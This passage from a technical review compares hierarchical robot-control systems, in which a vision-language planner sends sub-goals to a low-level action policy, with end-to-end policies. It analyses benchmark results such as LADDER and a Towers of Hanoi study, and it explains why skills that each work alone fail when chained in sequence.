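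The VLA also accepts pixel coordinates in the camera image. A *point* marks a place, such as where to grasp, and a *gripper trace* lists the pixels that the gripper should pass through. Both let the planner indicate an object without relying on its name. In one example, the planner points at a banana so that the policy won't confuse it with a yellow toy duck. In another, the robot reaches for the wrong object after the command "move to toothbrush", so the planner switches to a point. But pixel coordinates don't specify depth, and the policy still has to work out how high the object is and how to turn the wrist.

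Robot datasets rarely contain such commands, so Chen and colleagues generated them. Existing vision models located the objects and the gripper in each recording, and a VLM divided the recording into subtasks and described each one in every style. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. During training, the VLA received a randomly chosen command for each frame.

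*HiVLA* uses the planner's box around the target object to crop a close-up from the full-resolution image. This preserves detail on small objects that a shrunken image of the whole scene would lose. *HiVLA* also encodes the position of each part of the close-up in the original image, because the close-up alone wouldn't show where the object is on the table.

A *goal image* shows what the scene should soon look like. In π0.7, a separate image generator receives the current camera images and the sentence, and draws the desired result from each camera's viewpoint. The base view mostly shows where the objects should end up, and the wrist view shows how the gripper should hold them. Ai and colleagues trained the generator on the last frame of each recorded subtask. A goal image doesn't show the route or the force to apply, but it does specify details that a sentence leaves open, such as the exact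 spot on the plate, and some of these may be unnecessary or wrong.

Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes a model for humanoid robots in which the sub-goal is a *learned vector*, a list of numbers that one network passes to another. The vector gets its meaning from training, so it can carry distinctions that are hard to put into words. But a person can't read it, and a different planner couldn't produce it without learning the same encoding.

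A *pose* gives the position and orientation of the gripper, or a target angle for every joint. Some systems pass poses from one learned level to another. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, for example, describes a network that sends joint targets for the whole body to a second network, which keeps the robot balanced. A pose is precise but doesn't specify the object or the purpose. If the carrot rolls away after the planner has chosen a pose, a low-level policy that receives only the pose will close the gripper where the carrot used to be.

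Finally, a planner can call a motion primitive with arguments such as an object and a grasp. Some primitives can check their own result. *LADDER*'s PSP-Agent, for example, uses a depth image to check that a grasped object has left its starting place. The planner can control only what the primitive's arguments cover, so if there is no argument for grip strength, it can't specify a gentle grasp for a ripe tomato.

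### Hi Robot

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter et al., 2025) describes a system that passes sentences between the planner and the low-level policy and follows long, conversational requests. For example, a user might ask for a vegetarian sandwich, mention a pickle allergy, and interrupt halfway with "that's all, no more". The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested the system on a single arm, a pair of arms and a two-armed robot on wheels.

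Both levels start from the same small VLM, PaliGemma-3B. The planner is fine-tuned to output commands such as "pick up one slice of bread". The low-level policy, a VLA called π0, receives these commands in place of the user's request, so the word "vegetarian" is not in its input. It also takes the robot's joint positions, and it outputs *action chunks*, each a short series of future actions.

The planner runs again after one second, or sooner if the user speaks. If the robot is carrying a bowl to the bin and the user says "that's not trash", the planner receives the remark and the current images, so it can tell that "that" refers to the bowl. It can then output a new command and a spoken reply. The system plays the reply through a speaker and removes it before passing the command to the low-level policy. After a correction such as "leave it alone", the user can signal that the robot may return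 to its earlier task.

The hard part was finding training data for the planner. Human operators had recorded demonstrations by controlling the robots remotely, and each recording had a label such as "make a sandwich". Shi and colleagues cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labelled these too, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce". They also extracted small corrective movements automatically. But the recordings didn't include people asking for a sandwich without pickles or telling the robot to stop.

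Shi and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the skill. They gave a large VLM the camera images, the skill label $g_t$ and the labels of the skills before it, and asked for something that a user might have said to bring about that skill, with a suitable reply from the robot:

$$(c_t, u_t) \sim p_{\mathrm{gen}}(c, u \mid o_t, g_0, \dots, g_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the invented request and $u_t$ is the robot's reply. If the robot picks up a KitKat, the VLM might invent the request "Can you get me something sweet?". The planner then learns the reverse, predicting "pick up KitKat" from the images and the request. The earlier labels keep each invented request consistent with the steps already done. If the sandwich already has lettuce and tomato, for example, the request can ask for something that sensibly comes next. To get variety, Shi and colleagues specified types of situation, including prohibitions,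 corrections and personal constraints. In one example, the user is lactose intolerant and the robot replies that it won't add cheese.

With this method, every command in the planner's training data describes something a robot actually did, which steers the planner towards commands the low-level policy can follow. A version without the invented requests matched its commands to the images well, but it ignored remarks like "this is not trash" and added pickles when told not to.

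The planner still learns what the low-level policy can do only from these examples. Nothing in training shows it which commands the policy tends to fail at. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate planner for each kind of task, though they expect one planner could handle them all.

### Separate models: Gemini Robotics 2 and π0.7

Google DeepMind splits the two levels between Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans, and Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A smaller VLA runs on the robot for places without a reliable internet connection. In version 1.5, the planner gave the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). An earlier planner in this series supplied TiPToP's symbolic goals.

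Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe the hand-over as a tool call. A developer lists what the robot can do as tools, which may include a VLA, a navigation routine or a web search. The planner receives live video and calls whichever tool suits the next step. The low-level controller can be any VLA or a classical controller. In one demonstration, the planner fetches a snack using the built-in navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with a person operating the robot remotely in place of a VLA, which was possible only because a person can follow the planner's instructions.

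π0.7 has separate models too, but its low-level policy gets more information. This VLA has about 5 billion parameters, and its input can include the overall task ("clean the kitchen"), the current sub-goal ("open the fridge door"), goal images, and labels for the desired speed and quality. In Dayan and Hinton's terms, this gives up information hiding. In training, Ai and colleagues left out parts of this input at random, so the policy also works when some of them are missing.

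A planner for π0.7, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, can be trained through coaching. A person first talks the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one sub-goal at a time. Ai and colleagues then fine-tune a copy of π0.7 on the record of that session, so that it outputs the next sub-goal from the images, the task and the earlier sub-goals. With this copy as the planner, the robot can do the task without the person.

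### Both levels in one network: Helix

Figure describes Helix as a single neural network, although it has two parts. System 2 (S2), a VLM with 7 billion parameters, takes the images and the command and compresses everything relevant to the task into one vector. System 1 (S1), which has 80 million parameters, combines this vector with its own view of the scene to produce the movements of the torso, head, arms and fingers. The names come from Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

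Figure trained S1 and S2 together on about 500 hours of demonstrations. As with Hi Robot, a VLM labelled each recorded clip with an instruction that would have led to the action in it. During training, corrections for S1's errors passed back through the vector and adjusted S2 as well, so S2 could learn to send vectors that were useful to S1, whereas Hi Robot's planner had no way to learn from its policy's errors. S1 also estimates how much of the task is complete, so the robot can tell when to start the next behaviour.

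Joint training may damage the planner's general reasoning. *HiVLA* keeps its planner separate because fine-tuning a VLM on robot data tends to have this effect. π0.7 takes a middle course inside the VLA. Its VLM part still trains on robot data but receives no corrections from the part that produces the movements. Figure's post doesn't compare Helix with a version in which S2 stayed fixed, so we can't tell from it how much general ability S2 lost. Figure also presents the split as a way to improve the parts separately. That is harder to reconcile with joint training, because changing S2 would presumably alter what the vector means and require retraining S1.

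Figure added a third level in Helix 02 called System 0, a network of 10 million parameters that tracks S1's joint targets while keeping the robot balanced. It learned in simulation from over 1,000 hours of human movement data, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure released Helix 2.5 in September 2026. According to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, its main advance was pretraining on a large dataset of human behaviour. Figure then sent robots to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where it had collected no data.

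### Why the levels run at different speeds

S1 produces 200 actions a second, while S2 updates its vector 7 to 9 times a second, so S1 uses each vector for 22 to 29 actions. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 millimetres between S1's corrections. If S2 controlled it directly, the hand would travel about 6 centimetres between corrections, enough to knock over a glass. In Helix 02, System 0 runs faster still, at 1,000 commands a second, because balance and contact can change within milliseconds.

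A planner can usually tolerate the longer running time of a large network because its sub-goals change slowly. The carrot may start to slip at any moment, but "put the carrot on the plate" stays the right sub-goal for several seconds. Shi and colleagues give the same reason for running their planner only about once a second.

The planner runs infrequently mainly to save computation. In Hu and colleagues' tests, results generally improved when the vision-language model (VLM) ran more often, since a long interval between calls can waste the time available for a task with several steps. They recommend returning control to the planner every 4 to 8 seconds, which avoids most of the computation and loses very little performance.

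The simplest thing for the robot to do while the planner computes is stand still. *LADDER* pauses its simulation during this time, so slow planning doesn't count against a system's time limit. Gemini Robotics ER 2 instead works on the next step while the robot carries out the current one. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, that with this approach the scene can change during the computation and leave the target out of date.

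Helix constantly faces a small version of this problem because S2 and S1 run on separate processors. S2 keeps writing its latest vector to shared memory, and S1 uses whatever vector is there, which is based on a slightly old image. Figure therefore built the same delay into training by giving S2 slightly older inputs than S1, so S1 learned to act on an outdated vector.

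## Does a hierarchy finish more tasks than an end-to-end policy?

A hierarchy usually finishes more tasks than an end-to-end policy when the tasks have several steps, but usually not when they have only one. The 2026 studies mostly support this, although in several of them the hierarchy got information or practice that the end-to-end policy didn't. The kind of hierarchy also matters a great deal. On *LADDER*, an end-to-end policy completes 11% of the tasks, while systems with a planner complete from 9% to 62%.

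### The same policy with and without a planner

The simplest way to measure what a planner adds is to compare the same VLA when it gets the whole instruction and when it gets one sub-goal at a time from a planner. *LADDER* makes this comparison in simulation on 145 tasks of 1 to 10 sub-goals. Nearly all the longer tasks keep every sub-goal of a shorter one and add more. The objects stay the same size, so grasping shouldn't get harder as tasks get longer. Two groups of tasks use the WidowX arm, and another uses a Franka arm controlled by π0.5, a 2025 VLA from Physical Intelligence. Every system attempts 2,024 episodes, and an episode counts as a success only if the system meets every sub-goal and constraint.

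The table gives success rates in per cent, pooled over all three groups.

| System | 1 sub-goal | 2 sub-goals | 5 sub-goals | 10 sub-goals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 85.4 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| VLA, gripper variant with a check | 80.2 | 58.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 25.0 |
| VLA, VoLo | 79.2 | 57.6 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 25.3 |
| VLA, simulator as planner and checker | 80.2 | 64.7 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
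| TiPToP | 58.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| CaP-X | 70.8 | 50.8 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 25.0 |
| PSP-Agent | 80.2 | 71.5 | 27.3 | 8.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-Policy | 89.6 | 86.4 | 51.9 | 39.0 | 62.0 |

With one sub-goal, the planner has no clear effect. The gap between 85.4% and 80.2% is five episodes out of 96, which could easily be chance. With two sub-goals, the planner roughly doubles the VLA's success rate. With five, the VLA never succeeds alone and succeeds only 8% of the time with the planner. So a planner helps this kind of VLA complete somewhat longer tasks, but it still fails at almost all of the longest ones.

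Better planning couldn't have helped these VLAs much more. In the fourth row, the simulator supplies the correct list of sub-goals and signals when the robot has achieved each one. That raises success to only 29.6%, four or five percentage points above the best systems that have to infer both from images.

Some of the planner's benefit comes from turning awkward instructions into plain ones like those the VLA learned from, and has little to do with task length. For instructions like "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", the VLA alone succeeds 0.6% of the time and the gripper variant with a check succeeds 39.3% of the time. For tasks with identical objects, such as "put both corn cobs on the cloth", the two score about the same, 29.7% and 30.5%.

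The VLAs in this comparison had learned from demonstrations of short tasks, and *LADDER* gave them no further training. The comparison therefore measures what a planner adds to a short-task policy, but not how well a VLA would do after training on long tasks.

The real-robot results follow the same pattern. On a WidowX, the VLA alone completed 16 of 24 single-sub-goal episodes but only 1 of 84 with two or three sub-goals. With the planner and the check, it completed 26 of those 84. On a Franka, in tasks with two to five sub-goals, success rose from 2 of 36 to 21 of 36.

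Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simulated ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot. They tested three kinds of task, with five tasks of each kind and 200 trials per task:

- Short-horizon tasks, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
- Long-horizon tasks, such as putting three cubes into a cup.
- Reasoning tasks, which describe the target indirectly, such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl".

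All three systems in the table below use the same VLA. In the naive hierarchy, the VLM doesn't reason at length before answering, gets raw images, keeps no memory and hands control back on a timer. The best hierarchy combines the options that did best when tested separately.

| Success (%) | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6 | 25.3 | 50.9 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6 | 40.6 | 66.5 |
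| Best hierarchy | 78.2 | 67.1 | 80.9 |

The best hierarchy had two advantages that the VLA alone lacked and that a fair comparison would leave out. The simulator gave it a record of which objects were touching, which it used to describe the scene and judge success. The system also ran each task ten times beforehand, and a VLM then summarised what the VLA could and couldn't do. Tests that changed one component at a time give a rough idea of how much these advantages add on long tasks. Replacing the contact record with boxes that the VLM drew itself lowered success from 52.4% to 47.9%, and adding the summary of earlier episodes raised it from 52.4% to 60.0%. The naive hierarchy had neither advantage, so its 15-point gain over the VLA alone, from 25.3% to 40.6%, is probably the better estimate of what a planner adds by itself.

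The real ALOHA robot is a fairer test of the best design, because there it used boxes and had no simulator data. Over five trials of putting fruit on plates of the matching colour, the best hierarchy placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, the naive one 9, and the VLA alone 3. With only 15 fruits, the difference between 12 and 9 could be chance, but the gap to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a different VLM and VLA on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. Each task asked for two objects by description, for example "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" followed by a drink to pour over cereal. The best hierarchy succeeded in 83.8% of trials, the naive one in 70.0% and the VLA alone in 43.3%. The tasks were both long and indirectly worded, so the results can't show which hurt the VLA more.

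### Would a better low-level policy make the planner unnecessary?

Hu and colleagues expected a planner to still be useful once VLAs carry out short commands almost perfectly. To test this, they imitated such a VLA with a scripted controller that reads the simulator's state. A parser searches each command for a known verb and known nouns. If it finds them, the controller carries out the command almost without error. Otherwise, it does nothing.

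On a set of difficult long tasks, the full hierarchy with this controller succeeded about 95% of the time. When Hu and colleagues removed the scene description or the memory, or replaced the whole upper level with the naive version, success could fall to nearly zero. They conclude that the design of the hierarchy will still matter when low-level policies improve.

The result shows that an excellent low-level policy can't make up for a poor planner. It is weaker evidence about future VLAs. The scripted controller is inherently unable to follow a long instruction, so the experiment builds in the limitation that makes a planner necessary. The script also does nothing when an instruction is worded a little oddly, whereas a real VLA usually attempts something. A planner with no memory could therefore send the script the same unusable instruction repeatedly, which might be why memory mattered here.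 With a learned VLA, keeping more or less of the current episode in memory had made little difference.

### Planners that call motion primitives

GPT-Policy has the highest score on *LADDER* at 62%, followed by PSP-Agent at 40.1%. Both call motion primitives instead of a VLA, and both score higher than the VLA did with perfect planning. On these tasks, the largest gains came from replacing the learned low-level policy.

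GPT-Policy gives its VLM very simple tools for moving the hand to a position, moving it in small steps, opening or closing the gripper, and getting the 3D location of a point in the image. The VLM chooses one call at a time, gets a new image after each, and uses 12 to 17 calls per completed sub-goal. This is a borderline hierarchy by Liu's rule that sub-goals shouldn't be too detailed for the planner, because the VLM is close to choosing the actions itself. The result could equally support the view that one sufficiently capable model can control a robot directly if it has time to process a new image and reason between movements.

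Several differences make its lead hard to interpret:

- In simulation, the systems that call tools or primitives get exact depth from the simulator. The VLAs have to judge distance from ordinary images.
- GPT-Policy uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while PSP-Agent, VoLo and the gripper variant use Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 22 points between GPT-Policy and PSP-Agent could come from the model, the method or both.
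- Because the simulation pauses during computation, a robot that stops to think dozens of times loses nothing on the benchmark, but it would be slow in a kitchen.
- GPT-Policy costs up to $4.02 per episode in VLM fees, against about 5 cents for the gripper variant with a check. For each success it costs up to $6.49, and PSP-Agent costs 33 cents.

Exact depth is probably not the main explanation, at least for PSP-Agent. On the physical arms, a separate network estimated depth from the camera images, and PSP-Agent still completed 76% of the WidowX tasks with two or three sub-goals, against 31% for the VLA with a planner. On the Franka it completed 75%, against 58%. The Franka figure is somewhat flattering because, in the five-object task, PSP-Agent had about twice as many time steps as the other systems, and its reported result comes from a second run. PSP-Agent failed all 12 episodes of the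 first run, which *LADDER* leaves out of its totals without explaining why the run was repeated. Counting the first run instead would lower its Franka score to 67%. GPT-Policy's 62% comes from simulation, and it has no real-robot results.

### TiPToP beats a VLA in one study and struggles in another

Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations from the same type of Franka set-up. Over 165 trials in 28 scenes, TiPToP succeeded 98 times and π0.5-DROID 55 times, although TiPToP used no robot training data.

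| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one object, nothing in the way | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractor: other objects around the target | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Semantic: "pick up the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step: several actions or an obstacle | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

TiPToP did worse than π0.5-DROID on simple scenes overall because of one scene, where it failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin and π0.5-DROID succeeded in nine. TiPToP's convex hulls fit bananas badly. In the other four simple scenes, TiPToP had 22 successes and π0.5-DROID had 18.

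Who ran the trials may also matter. On eight real scenes that its developers tested, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and the end-to-end policy in 9. On 15 other real scenes, which an external team tested on its own robot, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 trials and the end-to-end policy in 27. The developers' scenes included obstacles and tight packing, which suit a geometric planner, so the larger margin doesn't necessarily reflect biased testing. The external result is still safer to rely on.

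TiPToP was also faster than π0.5-DROID in five of six timed scenes and tied in the sixth, although it spends many seconds planning before it moves. π0.5-DROID often hovered over an object and tried the grasp several times. The times cover only successful trials.

On *LADDER*, TiPToP completes 9.4% of the tasks, no better than the VLA alone. On the Franka tasks, where the VLA is a close relative of π0.5-DROID, the two perform almost equally (17.3% for TiPToP and 19.6% for the VLA). So a stronger baseline doesn't explain the change.

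The main reason is that TiPToP often finds no plan. It finds none for 5.2% of the sub-goals on tasks with one sub-goal, and for 74.0% on tasks with five. TiPToP needs a complete solution to the whole instruction before the arm moves, so one object it can't fit into the plan stops it from moving any of the others. Each added object also lengthens the plan skeletons and gives the optimiser more grasps, placements and collisions to reconcile at once. Scripted controllers had completed every layout, so the tasks were possible. These failures look like the ones described for cuTAMP earlier, where optimisation misses a solution that exists. Most of Shen and colleagues' scenes needed only one object or a few, so this weakness was less likely to show up.

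Another problem is that TiPToP's goals describe only the final scene. If the robot has to move a carrot to a plate and then to a towel, the goal is only that the carrot is on the towel, so a plan that skips the plate satisfies it. A goal that required the carrot to be on both at once would have no solution. TiPToP scored 0.3% on tasks where an object has to stop somewhere on the way and 0% on tasks where an object returns to an earlier place. GPT-Policy, which chooses its next movement from the current image and the instruction, scored 71.7% and 43.5%.

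TiPToP looks at the scene only once, so it doesn't notice if it slips on an object, and a task with ten objects gives it ten chances to slip. Its low score therefore seems to come more from planning everything in advance than from combining a planner with a classical controller. CaP-X and PSP-Agent also use classical control, but they look again during the task and reached 25.0% and 40.1%.

### End-to-end policies that trained on long tasks

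The end-to-end policies discussed so far had mostly practised short tasks. A fairer test would train an end-to-end policy on the long task itself.

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, did so with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a tower from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. Their version runs in a simulator and uses coloured blocks on three platforms. They compared three systems:

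- The *neuro-symbolic model* has a symbolic planner above small learned skills. It learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, and never saw a full game.
- The *end-to-end VLA* is π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with extra training on 300 recordings. Half of them were full three-block games. Its only command is "Play Towers of Hanoi".
- The *planner-guided VLA* is also π0, with training on the same recordings, but its commands are steps such as "Pick the blue block". During the test it got a correct, optimal plan, and the simulator told it when to go on to the next step.

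| Success (%) | One move | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic model | 99.0 | 95.0 | 78.0 |
| End-to-end VLA | 87.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Planner-guided VLA | 59.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

It is tempting to conclude that explicit planning beats end-to-end learning, but the planner-guided VLA had perfect plans and did worst of all. The first column explains most of the second. Three blocks take seven moves, so a system that gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, finishes with probability $p^7$:

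$$0.99^7 = 0.93, \qquad 0.87^7 = 0.38, \qquad 0.596^7 = 0.03$$

The measured rates were 0.95, 0.34 and 0. Differences in how reliably each system moves a single block can therefore roughly account for the three-block results, without any difference in planning. The match is partly luck, because the end-to-end VLA's failures weren't spread evenly. Many of its games ended after the first four of 14 pick and place steps, and most of those that got further finished.

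Planning matters more with four blocks, which neither VLA was trained on. The game takes 15 moves, so a success rate of 0.87 per move would let the end-to-end VLA finish about 12% of games ($0.87^{15}$), but it finished none. Both VLAs started as they would with three blocks, carrying the first block towards the right-hand platform when it should have gone to the middle one. The planner-guided VLA did this even though its command named the middle platform. The neuro-symbolic model produced a new plan and mostly carried it out.

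The neuro-symbolic model had advantages over the VLAs in its inputs and training data. All the systems started from the same two cameras and the robot's own joint and gripper readings. But the neuro-symbolic model first ran a detector, trained on this set of blocks, to estimate each block's position. Each skill then received only the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the gripper, which makes precise grasping much easier to learn from 50 examples. People had also labelled the high-level states in its demonstrations, and a user gave it the starting state and goal in a form it could plan with. The VLAs had to learn the colours, positions and rules from images and actions.

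A training setting may also have contributed to the VLAs' lack of precision. By default, π0's training code converts recordings of absolute positions into relative movements. Duggan and colleagues left this setting on, although their recordings already contained relative movements. They report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern, but they give no success rates for that version.

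The study supports only the narrower claim that a symbolic planner with specialised skills can be far more reliable than a fine-tuned general model when a task has fixed rules and a few known objects. The neuro-symbolic model also trained in 34 minutes, while each VLA took about 40 hours and used roughly 80 times as much energy. The study is poor evidence that adding a planner to a VLA helps, because the planner-guided VLA did worse than the end-to-end one. Duggan and colleagues suggest that learning many different commands made the planner-guided VLA less precise, while the end-to-end VLA could partly memorise one game.

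In a test of whether VLMs could supply the plans, GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan for 84% of the puzzles, and two smaller VLMs wrote no valid plans.

*RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expanded the training data in stages. It began with 20 demonstrations of each of ten short tasks, such as opening a drawer. It then added short tasks with changes in colour, lighting or object size, then five demonstrations of each of four long tasks, and finally single examples of altered versions of those long tasks. The extra data improved performance on long tasks, but a substantial gap remained. Policies without a planner did badly at combining skills, and the hierarchies were also brittle because errors in planning and execution accumulated. With so few long-task demonstrations, the study doesn't settle what a large amount of such data would do.

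BEHAVIOR-1K simulates household chores that require a robot to move around a home. A 2025 competition used 50 of them, with 10,000 human demonstrations lasting 1,200 hours in total, but the winning entry succeeded only 12.4% of the time. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) placed the end-to-end VLA that came second inside a hierarchy without further training. A language model splits the chore into navigation and manipulation sub-goals. A classical path planner drives the robot to the right place, and the VLA takes over near the object. A VLM then checks whether the manipulation worked.

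Average task progress, the share of a chore's goal conditions that hold at the end, rose from about 8% with the end-to-end policy to 17% with the hierarchy across all 50 chores. This is the headline 113% improvement. The hierarchy did better on 31 chores, the same on 16 and worse on 3. Both systems scored zero on 15 of the 16 ties.

On 12 of the chores, Choe and colleagues also tested a version with the language model's sub-goals and the VLM check but no path planner, so the VLA had to drive the robot too. The VLA alone met 14% of the goal conditions. Adding the sub-goals and the check raised this to 20%, and adding the path planner raised it to 29%. Splitting the task into sub-goals helps because the VLA can get the order wrong. In one chore it picked up two candles before opening the cabinet where they belonged, so it had no free hand to open the door. The path planner helps with distant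 or hidden objects, for example by letting the robot search methodically for a trash can that wasn't visible from its starting position.

The hierarchy had a map with labelled rooms, which the VLA didn't get. Choe and colleagues argue that a household robot could reasonably have one. The map may explain part of the gain in navigation, but it can't explain the improvement from splitting alone.

Hierarchies have outperformed end-to-end policies in navigation. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2023) asked robots to find everyday objects in six unfamiliar homes. A modular system, with learned perception and exploration above a classical path planner, succeeded 90% of the time. An end-to-end policy trained in simulation succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the real homes, because real images looked too different from simulated ones.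 The modular system's planner was partly shielded from that difference because it worked from a map rather than directly from pixels. Current VLAs learn from large numbers of real images, so the end-to-end policy's drop is a poor guide to how they would perform.

### Where end-to-end policies do better

End-to-end policies can react throughout a movement. In a scene where the robot had to put red cubes on a plate, π0.5-DROID succeeded in all five attempts and TiPToP in one. When grasps slipped, π0.5-DROID tried again. This is an advantage over open-loop execution, not over hierarchies in general, because a hierarchy that observes the scene again after each attempt can also retry, as GPT-Policy and the gripper variant with a check do.

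Classical low-level control has a more basic difficulty with contact-rich movement, such as folding cloth, threading a cable or opening a stiff door, because the forces and shapes involved are hard to describe in advance. Shen and colleagues propose using learned policies for such skills inside a planner like theirs. The comparisons in this section contain little direct evidence on these skills, because most of their tasks consist of picking things up and putting them down. *LADDER* excludes pushing, sliding and hinged objects, and the TiPToP evaluation left out the opening and closing tasks of a benchmark it otherwise used. In one relevant case, Choe and colleagues found that the VLA was better than their path planner at getting through narrow doorways while carrying something, and they blame the planner's interference for the chores where the hierarchy did worse. Neither system scored at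 all on chores that depend on fine manipulation, such as attaching a camera to a tripod, where the hierarchy relies on the same VLA for the difficult part.

On short tasks with plain instructions, a planner adds little. The VLA alone did as well as the gripper variant on single-sub-goal tasks in *LADDER*, and as well as the naive hierarchy on short-horizon tasks in Hu and colleagues' study. The planner still takes time and costs money on these tasks, and it can introduce mistakes.

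An end-to-end policy can also do better when it has trained on the right data. Shen and colleagues tested TiPToP on the nine pick-and-place tasks in MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, running 1,000 episodes of each. TiPToP scored 46.1% overall, the best result on the public leaderboard among systems that hadn't trained on data from the benchmark's own simulator. MolmoBot, an end-to-end VLA that had trained on such data, scored 60.1%. TiPToP beat it on only one task, placing an object next to another. A lab that can collect or simulate plenty of data for its own tasks may therefore do better without a planner, at least for single pick-and-place movements.

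On the same leaderboard, TiPToP's advantage depends heavily on which policy it is compared with. π0.5-DROID, which lost to TiPToP 55 to 98, scored only 13.6% and came last. WALL-OSS-0.5, a stronger VLA that also hadn't trained on the benchmark's data, scored 41.3%, within five points of TiPToP, and beat it on three of the nine tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute TiPToP's lead on the other tasks to complicated referring instructions. That can't fully explain the lead, since three of the five tasks on which TiPToP led this group are variants of plain picking. In all these scores, an episode counts as a success if the goal held at any moment, which is more lenient than checking at the end.

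The gap on long tasks may also be narrowing as VLAs improve. On the Franka tasks in *LADDER*, π0.5 alone succeeded 19.6% of the time, against 25.6% with the gripper variant and 29.0% with VoLo. On the WidowX tasks, which used a different VLA, the gripper variant more than doubled the success rate. The Franka and WidowX tasks also differ in their scenes and time limits, so the VLA may not be the only reason for the smaller gap on the Franka. The Franka systems were even closer in the share of all sub-goals they completed, with 56.6% for π0.5 alone, 56.1% for the gripper variant and 62.0% for VoLo. When Cosmos-3, a newer model from NVIDIA, replaced π0.5, the success rate of the VLA alone dropped to 11.1%, and VoLo raised it to 25.6%.

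## Why do skills that work alone fail in sequence?

Skills that work alone fail in sequence partly because every sub-goal has to be achieved. A policy that achieves each of $n$ sub-goals independently with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^n$. This calculation roughly accounted for the three-block Towers of Hanoi results.

In *LADDER*, the VLA succeeded in 85.4% of episodes with one sub-goal. At that rate it should complete five sub-goals about 45% of the time and ten about 21% of the time. Retries should help a great deal. With $k$ independent tries, the robot misses a sub-goal only if every try fails, so $p$ becomes

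$$p_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Two tries turn 0.854 into 0.979, and five sub-goals would then succeed 90% of the time.

The VLA fell far short of that even in the benchmark's most favourable test, where the simulator acted as planner and checker and the VLA could retry after a failure. It completed 11.1% of the tasks with five sub-goals. Since $0.111^{1/5} \approx 0.64$, we would expect this result from a policy that achieves each sub-goal 64% of the time.

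The comparison with 85.4% is a little unfair. In the favourable test, success on single-sub-goal tasks was 80.2%, including any retries that fitted into the time limit. With $p = 0.802$, the formula predicts 64% for two sub-goals, 33% for five and 11% for ten, while the measured rates were 64.7%, 11.1% and 2.9%. The formula fits two sub-goals almost exactly, but for five it predicts about three times the measured rate.

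### Why the sub-goals aren't independent

Longer tasks contain different objects. In the largest group of *LADDER* tasks, the single-sub-goal tasks involve only a carrot and a spoon, and many longer ones add eggplants. If the VLA is worse at grasping eggplants, its average success per sub-goal falls for a reason unrelated to sequence. The extra objects also crowd the table and give the arm more to bump into, which a learned policy may handle less well than the scripted controllers did.

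The sub-goals also share one time limit. In the favourable test on the WidowX arm, the robot repeated a failed sub-goal until it succeeded or the episode ended. It never started 22% of the sub-goals in one group of tasks and 43% in the other, because it was still working on earlier ones.

Repeated tries at the same sub-goal are not independent either. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested giving a robot eight attempts and keeping the best. From a normal starting state, this raised success from 35% to 100%, close to the 97% expected if attempts were independent. From the states that earlier skills left, eight attempts gave 0%. Extra tries don't help if the chance of success from the current state is zero.

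### The hand-off problem

Most learned skills imitate demonstrations, and the demonstrations of a skill all begin in similar states. Wagh and colleagues write $D_i$ for the distribution of states from which skill $i$ learned to start, and $T_{i-1}$ for the distribution of states in which the previous skill ends. If $f_i(s)$ is the chance that skill $i$ succeeds from state $s$, then a test of the skill alone and a test in sequence measure different averages:

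$$p_i^{\text{alone}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_i}[f_i(s)], \qquad p_i^{\text{chain}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim T_{i-1}}[f_i(s)]$$

In the options framework, a hand-off works when the previous option ends inside the initiation set of the next. Suppose a skill succeeds 95% of the time from inside its initiation set and 10% of the time from outside, and the previous skill ends inside that set 60% of the time. The skill then succeeds 95% of the time when tested alone from inside the set, but only 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% of the time in sequence, although neither skill has changed.

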